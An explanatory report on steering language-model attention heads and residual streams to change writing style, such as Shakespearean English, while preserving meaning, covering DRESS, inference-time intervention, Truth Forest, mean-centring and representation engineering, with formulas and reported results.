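# Steering attention heads to change a language model's writing style while preserving meaning

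## What does it mean to steer attention heads towards a writing style?

Activation steering methods change how a language model behaves without retraining it. They add a vector (a list of numbers) to the values the model computes internally as it generates each word. Attention-head steering does this at a few chosen attention heads, which are small parallel units inside each layer that gather information from earlier words. Researchers have used attention-head steering to make models more truthful and, more recently, to change their writing style.

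Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, introduced a steering method called DRESS. One of their test questions was "Which of these tourist attractions is the most visited?", with no list attached. The ordinary model replied that it needed a list. When DRESS steered the model towards Shakespeare's style, it answered "I require more data, for there are many tourist attractions world wide", and asked for a country or region to search. Under an older method, inference-time intervention, the model also wrote mock-Elizabethan English, but it proposed "The Great Wall of China, or the Colosseum of Rome", or else a royal park in London. Both steered answers have something of the register of the plays, meaning their typical vocabulary, grammar and tone, but only the DRESS answer keeps the meaning of the ordinary one.

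Given a question $q$, a model $M$ and example answers in a style $S$, the aim is to produce an edited model $M'$ whose answer $M'(q)$ is in style $S$ and keeps the meaning of the unedited model's answer $M(q)$, even if that answer is wrong. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Nerissa asks her mistress, whom she calls "Ladie", whether she remembers a certain Venetian, a scholar and a soldier. The unedited model mistook the lady for the Venetian. The model edited with DRESS repeated the mistake, recalling a "schollicall Dame of Venesia", which counts as faithful because it keeps the meaning of the unedited answer.

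Rewriting a given text is a different and older problem, called text style transfer. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) defines it as learning $p(t' \mid s, t)$, the probability of a new text $t'$ given an input text $t$ and a desired style attribute $s$. For example, "Please, let us know of your needs" might become "What do you want?". Work on text style transfer often defines style broadly. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) includes sentiment and emotion alongside formality and authorship. It is hard to see how changing a review's sentiment could preserve its meaning, so register is a safer target.

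Steering vectors can also be used to rewrite a source text in a particular author's style, as in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026). In that task, the prompt already contains the content. In question answering, the model has to work out the content during the same computation that the vector disturbs, so a clumsy edit can change the answer, as happened with the Great Wall.

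### Inside one transformer layer

Chat models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

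Attention comes first in each layer. A head takes the stream vectors of the current token and the earlier ones and turns each into a short value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It also computes a set of weights, which sum to one and set how much each token counts. The head output is the weighted sum

$$o = \sum_j A_j u_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $u_j$ is that token's value vector.

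This output is too short to go straight into the stream, so an output matrix converts it to full length. Software usually stacks the outputs of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the result is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix, $W_i$, and adding up the products. After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. If $x$ is the stream vector on entering the layer, then

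$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{H} W_i\, o_i, \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before each part.

### Adding a vector to a head output

Steering changes one term of the sum. At a chosen head $i$ it replaces $o_i$ with $o_i + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ the edit strength. Multiplying out gives

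$$W_i(o_i + \lambda v) = W_i o_i + \lambda W_i v.$$

Steering adds $\lambda W_i v$ to the stream on top of the head's usual contribution. If $v$ and $\lambda$ are constants, this addition is the same for every question and every token. In a toy example, the head outputs two numbers, the stream has three, and the rows of $W_i$ are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 3$, steering adds $(6, 0, 3)$ to every token's stream vector, whatever the head has computed.

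Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) note in *Inference-Time Intervention* that however many heads they edit, the additions within a layer add up to one constant vector. They can store this vector in the model as a bias term, which adds almost no computation. DRESS makes its edit at the same place, after the weighted sum and before the output matrix, but recalculates the edit's strength at each token.

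A head edit is therefore a stream edit with a restricted direction, because one head's slice of the output matrix can reach at most 64 or 128 independent directions in a stream that may have thousands. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) measures how a head's output differs with and without sound in the input, multiplies the difference by the head's slice to convert it into a stream edit, and adds the product directly to the stream.

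The effect of a constant gain on the text varies. The MLP and the later layers respond non-linearly to the altered residual stream, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next one.

"Attention steering" usually means changing a head's attention weights $A_j$, and so which tokens the head draws on, whereas adding $\lambda v$ to the head's output leaves those weights unchanged. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*. They describe an earlier method, PASTA, that rescales the weights to favour tokens the user has highlighted. Their own method alters the key vectors from which the model computes the weights, replacing a key $k$ with $k + gPk$, where $P$ projects onto directions associated with relevance and $g$ sets the gain. Such methods help when a model overlooks part of a long prompt. A style edit has a different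 purpose, since a question about tourist attractions contains nothing Shakespearean and reweighting its words would not change that. Adding $\lambda v$ leaves the attention weights unchanged only within the edited layer. Heads in later layers compute their weights from the altered stream, so their attention can shift as a side effect.

### Contrast pairs and linear probes

The vector $v$ should represent Shakespearean English and as little else as possible. Researchers find it using contrast pairs, which are two answers to the same question that have the same meaning, one in the ordinary style and one in the target style. In *King Lear*, Oswald complains "I am scarce in breath my Lord", and Kent answers "No Maruell, you haue so bestir'd your valour". Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write modern versions of lines like Kent's. For everyday questions they did the reverse, turning a plain answer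 about a $2,000 travel budget into one about "a purse of two thousand crowns".

They then run the model over the question with each answer in turn and record every head's output at the last token. For each head, they compute the difference $\delta = o^{+} - o^{-}$, where $o^{+}$ is the output for the Shakespearean answer and $o^{-}$ is the output for the plain one. Whatever the two answers share should largely cancel. The simplest steering vector is the average of $\delta$ over all the pairs.

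The better the pairs match, the cleaner that average is. GPT-4's version of Kent's reply begins "No wonder you've been acting so brave", which loses the joke, because Kent means that it is no wonder Oswald is out of breath. Isolated slips like this should mostly average out over thousands of pairs, but consistent differences will not. If the Shakespearean answers were also regularly longer or more flattering, the vector would pick up length and flattery as well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) identifies another source of contamination, superposition, which is the tendency of models to represent many features in overlapping sets of directions. Even a concept with its own direction may yield an impure vector when the data are finite and other features occur alongside it.

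A linear probe puts a related question to each head separately: can a simple classifier tell from this head's output which style the answer was in? The probe computes

$$p(o) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, o \rangle),$$

a weighted sum of the output's numbers, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues, working on truthfulness, and Ma and colleagues, working on style, both fit the weights $\theta$ on four fifths of the data and measure accuracy on the remaining fifth, where guessing would score 50%. Both then edit only the heads with the highest accuracy.

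High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the head's output, but not that the model uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treat these as two separate claims and note that only an intervention can test the second. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives an example from an experiment on Llama, modelled on inference-time intervention, with NormBank, a dataset of social norms. The best head's probe reached an accuracy of 0.785 on held-out data, yet steering the selected heads produced no gain, even when the answers were coded the same way as during vector extraction. Probe accuracy is a reasonable way to shortlist heads, but researchers have to check the steered text to see whether the choice was good.

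### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector to change a style makes sense only if style corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea to other concepts. Its best-known example is from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is approximately equal to the vector from "man" to "woman".

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false because, for example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as an exception. The survey therefore proposes stating the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset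 at a time. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, probes that distinguished black from white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" reached 99%.

For Shakespearean style, the claim would therefore be about one head in one chat model, tested on one set of pairs. Success in that test would be weak evidence about other heads and even weaker evidence about other authors' styles. General theory offers little help, because the derivations that Lee and colleagues review apply only to a model's last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

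A writing style also combines several features. Tran and colleagues derived separate vectors for aspects of an author's style, such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. The vectors shared a common component, but their remainders conflicted and carried stylistic information. Averaging the vectors keeps the common component and cancels part of the rest, so one direction per style may be a usable approximation that loses detail.

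### Why edit heads and not the whole stream

Every head edit ends up in the residual stream, so the argument for editing heads depends on where researchers measure the vector and how much of the model they leave unchanged. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering at the Source* that the stream is a poor place to measure because, by the middle of the network, it combines the output of many layers, including information about facts, place, time and truthfulness. A difference vector measured there includes some of this information as noise, which a stronger edit amplifies along with the style. A vector measured at one head contains only that head's output. This explanation of why stream edits damage text is a hypothesis, but their comparisons on persona traits mostly favour head edits.

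Leaving most heads untouched also seems to help. When Li and colleagues scored answers on truthfulness and informativeness together, the unedited model scored 30.5%. Editing every head raised the score to 35.4%, and editing only selected heads raised it to 42.3%, with the strength tuned separately in each case. This may be because, in each layer, their probes on many heads did no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones, so a vector added to those heads would have little to do with truth but could still disturb the output.

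All this assumes that heads specialise. Evidence for this dates back to at least 2019, when *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* found that some heads in translation models almost always attend to a neighbouring word, others follow particular grammatical relations, and others attend to the rarest words in a sentence. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) studied a modern chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that fewer than 7% of heads had an importance score above 0.001 across eight functions, including retrieval, syntax and arithmetic. Ma and colleagues extend the argument from heads to whole blocks. They edit attention but not the MLPs, arguing that attention tends to encode attributes of language while MLPs tend to do the reasoning. That division is loose at best, because the MLP in the same layer takes the edited stream as its input.

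Attention heads are also far from fully specialised. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an analysis of GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller model, in which most heads had several functions and only about 10% had one. A head that responds strongly to Shakespearean English may well carry other information too, and a vector measured at that head can include some of it. DRESS is designed to address this by editing only a few directions within each chosen head.

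## How does inference-time intervention choose and edit heads?

Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear probe on every attention head, selects the few dozen heads whose probes are most accurate, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output while the model writes. Li and colleagues developed it to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, answer more truthfully. To steer style, a researcher replaces the true and false answers in the probes' training data with stylised and ordinary ones.

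### The procedure

1. Run the model over each question followed by one of its answers, and record every head's output at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each answer yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.
2. Split the data 4:1. On the larger part, train one probe per head.
3. Measure each probe's accuracy on the smaller part, rank the heads by that accuracy and keep the top $K$.
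4. For each head $i$ that remains, choose a direction $\hat v_i$ of length one, pointing from the unwanted class of answers towards the wanted class. Compute $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the head's recorded outputs along that direction.
5. At every token the model generates, replace the head's output $o_i$ with

$$o_i + \alpha\,\sigma_i\,\hat v_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ is ITI's edit strength, which is the same for all the chosen heads. The factor $\sigma_i$ adjusts for differences in scale between heads. If one head's outputs typically vary by 0.1 along its direction and another's by 2, then $\alpha = 15$ moves them by 1.5 and 30 respectively. Without $\sigma_i$, an edit that barely changed one head's output could overwhelm another's.

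### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested ITI on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best head's probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. Fine-tuned language models classified each of the edited model's answers by whether it was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, because a model can avoid falsehood by refusing to answer.

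Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) give examples of such refusals in *Truth Forest*, a later variant of ITI. One trick question asks for the surname of a famous Jewish American businessman from New York, associated with the Democratic Party, whose first name is Bernie. The unedited Llama 2-Chat model wrongly answered "Bernie Sanders". The edited model replied "I have no comment", which the judge counted as a correction. The prompt had told the model to give that reply unless it was completely certain, so the edit may have worked partly by making the model follow this instruction more closely.

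As the edit strength rises, the combined score follows an inverted U. A weak edit changes little, a moderate one makes answers more truthful, and a strong one reduces informativeness more than it improves truthfulness. After trying many combinations of $K$ and $\alpha$, Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads, fewer than 5% of the total, and a strength of 15. These values have since become defaults, and IBM's steering toolkit documentation, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, lists both as the paper's settings for LLaMA-7B. The method does not fix these values, and the best strength was 20 in the original paper's experiment comparing directions.

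If a head's outputs follow a bell curve for both true and false answers, a probe accuracy of 83.3% implies that the two averages are less than two standard deviations apart. Shifting the output by fifteen standard deviations therefore moves it far past a typical true answer, into a range the head would rarely reach on its own. The model probably still works because each edited head contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

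### Probe weights or the difference of means

The direction in step 4 can be either the probe's weight vector $\theta$, already learned in the ranking step, or the difference of class means, $\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$. Here $\mu^{+}$ is the head's average output for the wanted class and $\mu^{-}$ is its average for the unwanted class. With contrast pairs, this difference equals the average of $\delta$ over all the pairs.

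Li and colleagues tested two directions, the probe weights and the difference of means, each at its best strength. Probe weights raised the true-and-informative score from 30.5% to 34.8%, and the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues reran the comparison and got 34.1% and 42.1%, from a baseline of 29.6%. A random direction scored 30.5%, so disturbing the chosen heads in an arbitrary way barely improves truthfulness.

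The direction that best separates two classes is not the best direction for moving between them. According to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), this is because a probe can classify better by using its weights to cancel out irrelevant variation.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. Shakespearean answers raise the first number by 1 on average and do not affect the second. The length of the answer moves both numbers up or down together, but the two styles have the same average length. The difference of means is then $\delta = (1, 0)$, which is exactly the effect of style. Let the covariance matrix within each class, which records how the numbers vary separately and together, be

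$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, a logistic probe's weights point along

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{2}{3},\, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

The probe subtracts half of the second number from the first. This removes some of the variation due to length and makes its predictions more accurate. But adding the same vector to the head's output also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to style, so the edit would needlessly affect length.

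They asked the model to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" true or false. They added each direction to the residual stream at a few tokens and measured how far the model moved towards the opposite label. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it did a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions derived from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the probe weights scored 0.13, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The difference of means often has the larger effect, but not always. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.58 against 0.55 for the probe weights, which did better at making the model label true statements false.

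Yan and Yao (2026) also provide evidence from individual heads in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, where they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from writing code with security holes. Steering with probe weights worked less well than steering with the difference of means for all five types of vulnerability they studied.

The difference of means is also more stable than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from separate halves of the same data, where an agreement of 1 means the directions are identical. For English text in one model, agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe weights. For Yoruba text in the same model, both were close to zero, so averaging does not make a direction reliable when the signal is weak.

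Editing with the difference of means improved truthfulness more than editing with probe weights, but it also changed the model's predictions more. Chen and colleagues measured how far each edit shifted next-word probabilities on ordinary web text, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.28 for the difference of means and 0.06 for probe weights. The larger shift may be acceptable when the goal is truthfulness, but it could matter more for a style edit, which has to keep the meaning of the unedited response.

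### Storing the edit as a bias

ITI's additions are constant, so within each layer they sum to one vector that a researcher can compute in advance. If $S$ is the set of chosen heads in the layer and $W_i$ is head $i$'s slice of the output matrix, that vector is

$$b = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i\, W_i\, \hat v_i.$$

The attention step then becomes $x' = x + \sum_i W_i o_i + b$, where $b$ is an ordinary bias term, a constant that the layer adds to its output. In LLaMA-7B, $b$ has 4,096 numbers, so adding it takes 4,096 additions per token, while multiplying by the layer's output matrix takes nearly 17 million multiplications. Editing every layer would add only 131,072 numbers to the model's roughly seven billion parameters. Anyone could then run the steered model with standard software.

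A bias acts on every token the model processes, including the question, while step 5 edits only the answer. IBM's toolkit lets users steer all tokens, only those after the prompt, or only the last few, but the narrower options need extra code during generation. A bias also cannot adapt to the text, so it cannot be used for methods such as DRESS that recalculate the edit strength at each token.

### Truth Forest

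ITI assumes that one direction per head is enough. Li and colleagues had already found signs that truthfulness occupies more than one, and Chen and colleagues built Truth Forest to use several. They train a series of probes on each head. Every probe after the first has to classify the answers while pointing in a new direction, because the training objective adds a penalty

$$c \sum_{j<k} \left|\langle \theta_j, \theta_k \rangle\right|,$$

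which is zero when all the probe directions are at right angles. With $c = 0.05$ the constraint is soft, so the directions end up only approximately orthogonal.

The name suggests that the model moves along many directions independently, but Truth Forest combines them into a single vector for each head:

$$v = \sum_{k} e^{-k}\, \theta_k.$$

In the main experiments, it uses three directions, 48 heads and a strength of 10. The first probe gets about 67% of the total weight, the second 24% and the third 9%. If the directions are orthogonal and of equal length, the combined vector is only about 21 degrees from the first probe's direction. Like ITI's vector, the combined vector is constant, so it can also be written as a bias term. The method chooses which heads to edit using only the first probe's accuracy.

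Averaged over a range of head counts and strengths, the true-and-informative score rose from 37.2% with one direction to 41.1% with three, then fell to 37.5% with six. The disturbance to ordinary text grew steadily as directions were added.

Most of Truth Forest's gain comes from another change, called Random Peek. ITI records head outputs at the last token, when the answer is complete and the model can only evaluate it, but applies the edit while the model is still generating the answer. Random Peek cuts each training answer at a random position and records the outputs there, so the probes learn from unfinished text similar to what the model will be processing during the edit.

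The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B. A dash marks a disturbance that they did not report.

| Direction | Where they recorded head outputs | True and informative (%) | Disturbance (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | – | 29.6 | 0 |
| One probe | last token | 34.1 | 0.06 |
| Orthogonal probes | last token | 36.7 | – |
| Difference of means | last token | 42.1 | 0.28 |
| One probe | random cut | 49.7 | – |
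| Orthogonal probes | random cut | 50.2 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | random cut | 63.2 | 0.36 |

When Random Peek is already in use, the extra probes add half a percentage point. The highest score, 63.2%, comes from a single difference of means, without orthogonal probes. Truth Forest's full version still beats ordinary ITI while disturbing the model much less. The results for both versions provide little evidence about performance beyond TruthfulQA. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Truth Forest raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 43.9% to 44.3%.

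Random Peek also changes the choice of heads. Only 19 of the 48 heads that ranked highest at the last token stayed in the top 48 under random cuts. A head's rank therefore depends heavily on where in the answer the researcher looks, which is a problem if the ranking is supposed to find the parts of the model that control truthfulness.

### Does a readable head control the output?

ITI's weakest step is assuming that if a probe can read a property from a head, editing that head will change the property. Once an early layer has written a sign of archaic English into the residual stream, heads in every later layer can detect it, so their probes will do well even if those heads have no part in choosing the next word. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with directions, since the one most correlated with truth may not be the one that affects the model's answers.

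The paper's results offer some support for the ranking because editing the selected heads worked better than editing all of them, as the previous section described. But that comparison changes the number of heads as well as their quality, so it cannot show how much the ranking contributes. A comparison with 48 randomly chosen heads would isolate the ranking's effect.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares two ways of choosing heads for reasoning problems, using 512 problems per setting. Choosing the heads whose outputs best separated the two classes gave no consistent advantage over choosing heads at random.

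In their study of insecure code, Yan and Yao tested whether heads with more accurate probes also have more effect on the model's output. They took the 256 heads with the best probes, silenced each in turn and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. For every type of vulnerability, the correlation between probe rank and effect was close to zero. The most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th, so ITI's usual cut-off of 48 would have missed it each time. Rank within the top 256 is therefore a poor guide to a head's effect. Probe accuracy may still help separate those heads from the remaining 768, which the study did not test.

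The steering results were mixed. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on a web page, the unedited model wrote vulnerable programs 54.9% of the time. Steering the probe-ranked heads reduced this to 52.9%, and steering heads ranked by their measured effect reduced it to 17.6%. But the more powerful edits often broke the programs. On a score that combines safety with working code, the probe-ranked heads did better for three of the five vulnerability types. Settings for both methods were chosen on the test questions, which gave both an advantage.

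Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found a sharper contrast in mathematics. They took the difference between a model's mean activations on questions it had answered correctly and on questions it had answered wrongly. Adding this difference at the eight heads with the most accurate probes reduced accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 42.4% to 23.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, although it rose from 66.8% to 73.8% on the easier GSM8K. When they instead chose eight heads by their predicted effect on the next word, the same kind of direction improved accuracy in all nine combinations. Those heads all came from the last few layers, so depth may account for part of the difference. The two classes also contained different questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions were hard. Contrast pairs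 avoid this problem by using the same question in both classes.

The same gap between reading and control appears among directions at a fixed place in the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates a general truth direction, which works across several subjects, from directions specific to one subject. When added to one layer, most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly, while the general direction had the opposite effect.

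Ranking heads can also fail when the information is spread across many of them. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports training probes on all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict when an answer would be more or less correct than the model's confidence implied. The top 48 heads held 15.8% of the total predictive signal, about three times an even share, but editing only those heads would leave most of the signal untouched.

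The problem most likely to affect style is that the probes' task may be too easy. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied ITI to simple instructions, such as writing only in lower case or ending every answer with "Hope this helps!". They trained probes to distinguish prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. For each instruction, the probes on between 643 and 745 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads reached 100% accuracy. ITI had to select 48 heads, so its choice among the hundreds that tied depended on how the software broke ties. For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect probes, but steering the selected heads never produced a successful answer.

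Shakespearean English offers cues that are just as obvious. If "thou" and "doth" appear in only one class, a probe can separate the classes without detecting anything subtler, and probes on many heads may do so equally well. Cai and colleagues used only 40 validation examples per instruction, so a larger set would break some of the ties. They also suggest using harder examples that lack the superficial cues, and choosing heads by how editing them changes held-out answers.

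## How do mean-centring and representation engineering edit whole layers?

Mean-centring and representation engineering add vectors to the residual stream, and in their original forms neither method selects heads. A researcher picks one or more layers, derives a vector for each from the residual stream at that layer, and adds it while the model generates text. Ma and colleagues used both methods as baselines for DRESS, but their descriptions leave out features of the originals.

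### Deriving the mean-centred vector

If a researcher has plenty of Shakespeare but no modern versions of the same lines, the simplest steering vector is the model's average activation on the Shakespeare text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works badly because a model's activations are offset from zero in a consistent direction whatever the text, a property known as anisotropy. This offset can dominate the average.

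They write each activation on the target text as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + n_i,$$

where $f$ represents the behaviour that the target texts share, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly it appears in activation $i$, $b$ is the offset common to all text, and $n_i$ is noise, meaning information that the other examples do not share. If the noise terms are independent and average to zero, they cancel over a large corpus, and the mean approaches

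$$\mu_{\text{target}} \to \bar\alpha f + b.$$

The average over a sample of general text, $\mu_{\text{general}}$, is approximately $b$. Subtracting it leaves the steering vector:

$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{general}} \approx \bar\alpha f.$$

As a toy example, let the Shakespeare direction be $f = (1, 0)$, the offset be $b = (0, 10)$ and $\bar\alpha = 1$. The uncentred average is $(1, 10)$, so adding it at strength 3 moves the stream 3 units towards Shakespeare and 30 units along the unrelated offset. Subtracting the general average first leaves $(1, 0)$.

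Mean-centring doesn't need contrast pairs or an opposite style. An earlier technique, activation addition (ActAdd), subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love". This is awkward for a genre like fantasy, which has no obvious opposite.

Mean-centring gives a less specific vector than contrast pairs do, because contrast pairs hold the content fixed, while mean-centring relies only on the variety of the corpus to average it out. Anything that most of the target texts share and general text lacks becomes part of $f$. For Shakespeare's plays, that would include archaic grammar, but probably also kings, daggers and the conventions of stage dialogue.

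### The original experiments

Jorgensen and colleagues worked with models released between 2019 and 2023, all far weaker than current ones. For their genre experiments, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories each in fantasy, science fiction and sports. They then compared the centred and uncentred vectors at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, using a technique called the logit lens, which ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary by their inner product with a vector. These were the top five tokens, some of which are only pieces of words:

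| Genre | With centring | Without centring |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Science fiction | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Sports | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |

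Without centring, the three lists are identical, which would be expected if a component shared by the genres were much larger than the differences between them. The genre information is still present but weak. At layer 40, "enchanted" ranks sixth in the uncentred fantasy list, behind words such as "massive".

To test the effect on generated text, they cut each story in half and had GPT-2 Small continue it for 80 tokens, adding the vector for a different genre at layer 3 with a strength of 60. They counted word stems found only in one genre's stories. In all three pairings they tried, steering made the new genre's words more frequent and the old genre's words less frequent. They also give an example from Llama-2 7B, steered towards fantasy at layer 25 with a strength of 3. The story opens with a boy kicking a football. In the unsteered version he says he wants to play professionally, and in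 the steered one he finds "a magical fairy" in the garden.

As the fairy shows, changing a story's genre changes what happens in it, so the experiment does not test whether the vector can alter wording while preserving meaning, which is the task in this report. Word counts are also a poor measure of quality. One basketball story steered towards fantasy trails off into "forever eternal forever", though GPT-2 Small often rambles without steering too. The published samples of science fiction steered towards sports contain battles and surging emotion but no recognisable sport. This is consistent with the token table, where the sports vector is associated with triumph and cheering rather than balls or goals.

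The choice of corpus matters as much as the arithmetic. In another experiment, GPT-2 Small continued toxic internet comments. A centred vector from affectionate paragraphs written by GPT-3.5 reduced toxicity more than the uncentred version or ActAdd, but it also made the text gushing: "She loved everything. She loved herself." A centred vector from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. A style vector built from love sonnets would presumably add romantic content as well as the sonnet style.

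Mean-centring's clearest numerical gain comes from a task unrelated to style. Jorgensen and colleagues added vectors to the 2021 model GPT-J to make it perform simple functions, such as answering "England:" with "London". They made each vector by averaging the model's activations over worked examples of the function, with or without centring. At layer 15, average accuracy across six functions was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the improvement came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

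Centring helped at only some layers, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to explain which ones. The Llama-2 models had much less anisotropy than GPT-J, so centring may matter less for them. In the GPT-2 models, the offset was smaller in the attention layers' output than in the residual stream.

### The version in the style benchmark

Ma and colleagues describe mean-centring as taking "the mean difference between paired activations". That is a different calculation. With $\mu^{+}$ for the average over Shakespearean answers and $\mu^{-}$ for the average over their plain counterparts, the two vectors are

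$$v_{\text{original}} = \mu^{+} - \mu_{\text{general}}, \qquad v_{\text{paired}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The original vector equals the paired vector plus $\mu^{-} - \mu_{\text{general}}$, the average difference between plain answers to these questions and general text. This extra term could include the subject matter and the manner of a chat assistant. The paired version removes it, but relies on thousands of lines rewritten by GPT-4.

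Pairing also makes a separate centring step unnecessary. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that subtracting one mean from another cancels any constant offset. This also applies to ITI's difference of means. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) attribute the paired calculation to another method, contrastive activation addition, so the baseline would be better named after that method.

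Ma and colleagues also edit several consecutive layers, whereas Jorgensen and colleagues edit one. If Ma and colleagues' code follows their description, the baseline's scores measure how well a paired difference works across a block of layers, not how well mean-centring would work in the situation it was designed for, with only a collection of Shakespeare and some general text.

### How representation engineering finds a direction

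*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader programme of reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling the model by changing those activations. Its reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps.

1. Design inputs that bring out the concept. To study honesty, they tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then follow both instructions with the same statement.
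2. Record the activations at the chosen layers. For behaviours such as honesty, they record every token of the response. For concepts such as happiness, they ask the model how much of the concept a scenario contains and usually record the last token.
3. Subtract the activations in each pair and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector.

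Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find a reading vector. The inner product of this vector with a new activation gives a score for the concept. With the honesty vector, this score distinguished the two instructions on unseen examples more than 90% of the time.

Both halves of each honesty pair contain the same response, so any difference in activations must come from the instruction. In DRESS's contrast pairs the answers themselves differ, so a vector built from them could simply reflect the presence of "thou". A style version of the honesty pairs could avoid this by placing "answer like Shakespeare" and "answer plainly" before identical text.

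### Signs and centring

Standard PCA subtracts the mean of its inputs before finding the directions in which they vary most. If every difference vector contains the same shift from plain to Shakespearean English, PCA removes that shift along with the mean.

If four differences are $(3, 1)$, $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$, where the first number is the effect of style and the second is noise, their mean is $(3, 0)$. Subtracting the mean leaves only the noise, so the first principal component is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to style.

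For behaviours, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every other difference. The inputs to PCA are

$$(-1)^i\left(A^{+(i)} - A^{-(i)}\right),$$

where $A^{+(i)}$ and $A^{-(i)}$ are the activations for the two halves of pair $i$. In the example, reversing the second and fourth differences gives $(3, 1)$, $(-3, -1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. Their mean is zero, the first number now varies the most, and PCA returns $(1, 0)$. For concepts, they usually pair unlabelled examples at random, so the differences already point both ways.

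According to their appendix, they normalise each difference, but it gives no formula. Floyed (2024) adapted code from their repository in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*. This code subtracts the mean of the inputs, runs PCA and keeps one direction per layer by default. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework, avoids the problem in another way. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both vectors, which leaves two opposite vectors for every pair and a mean of exactly zero.

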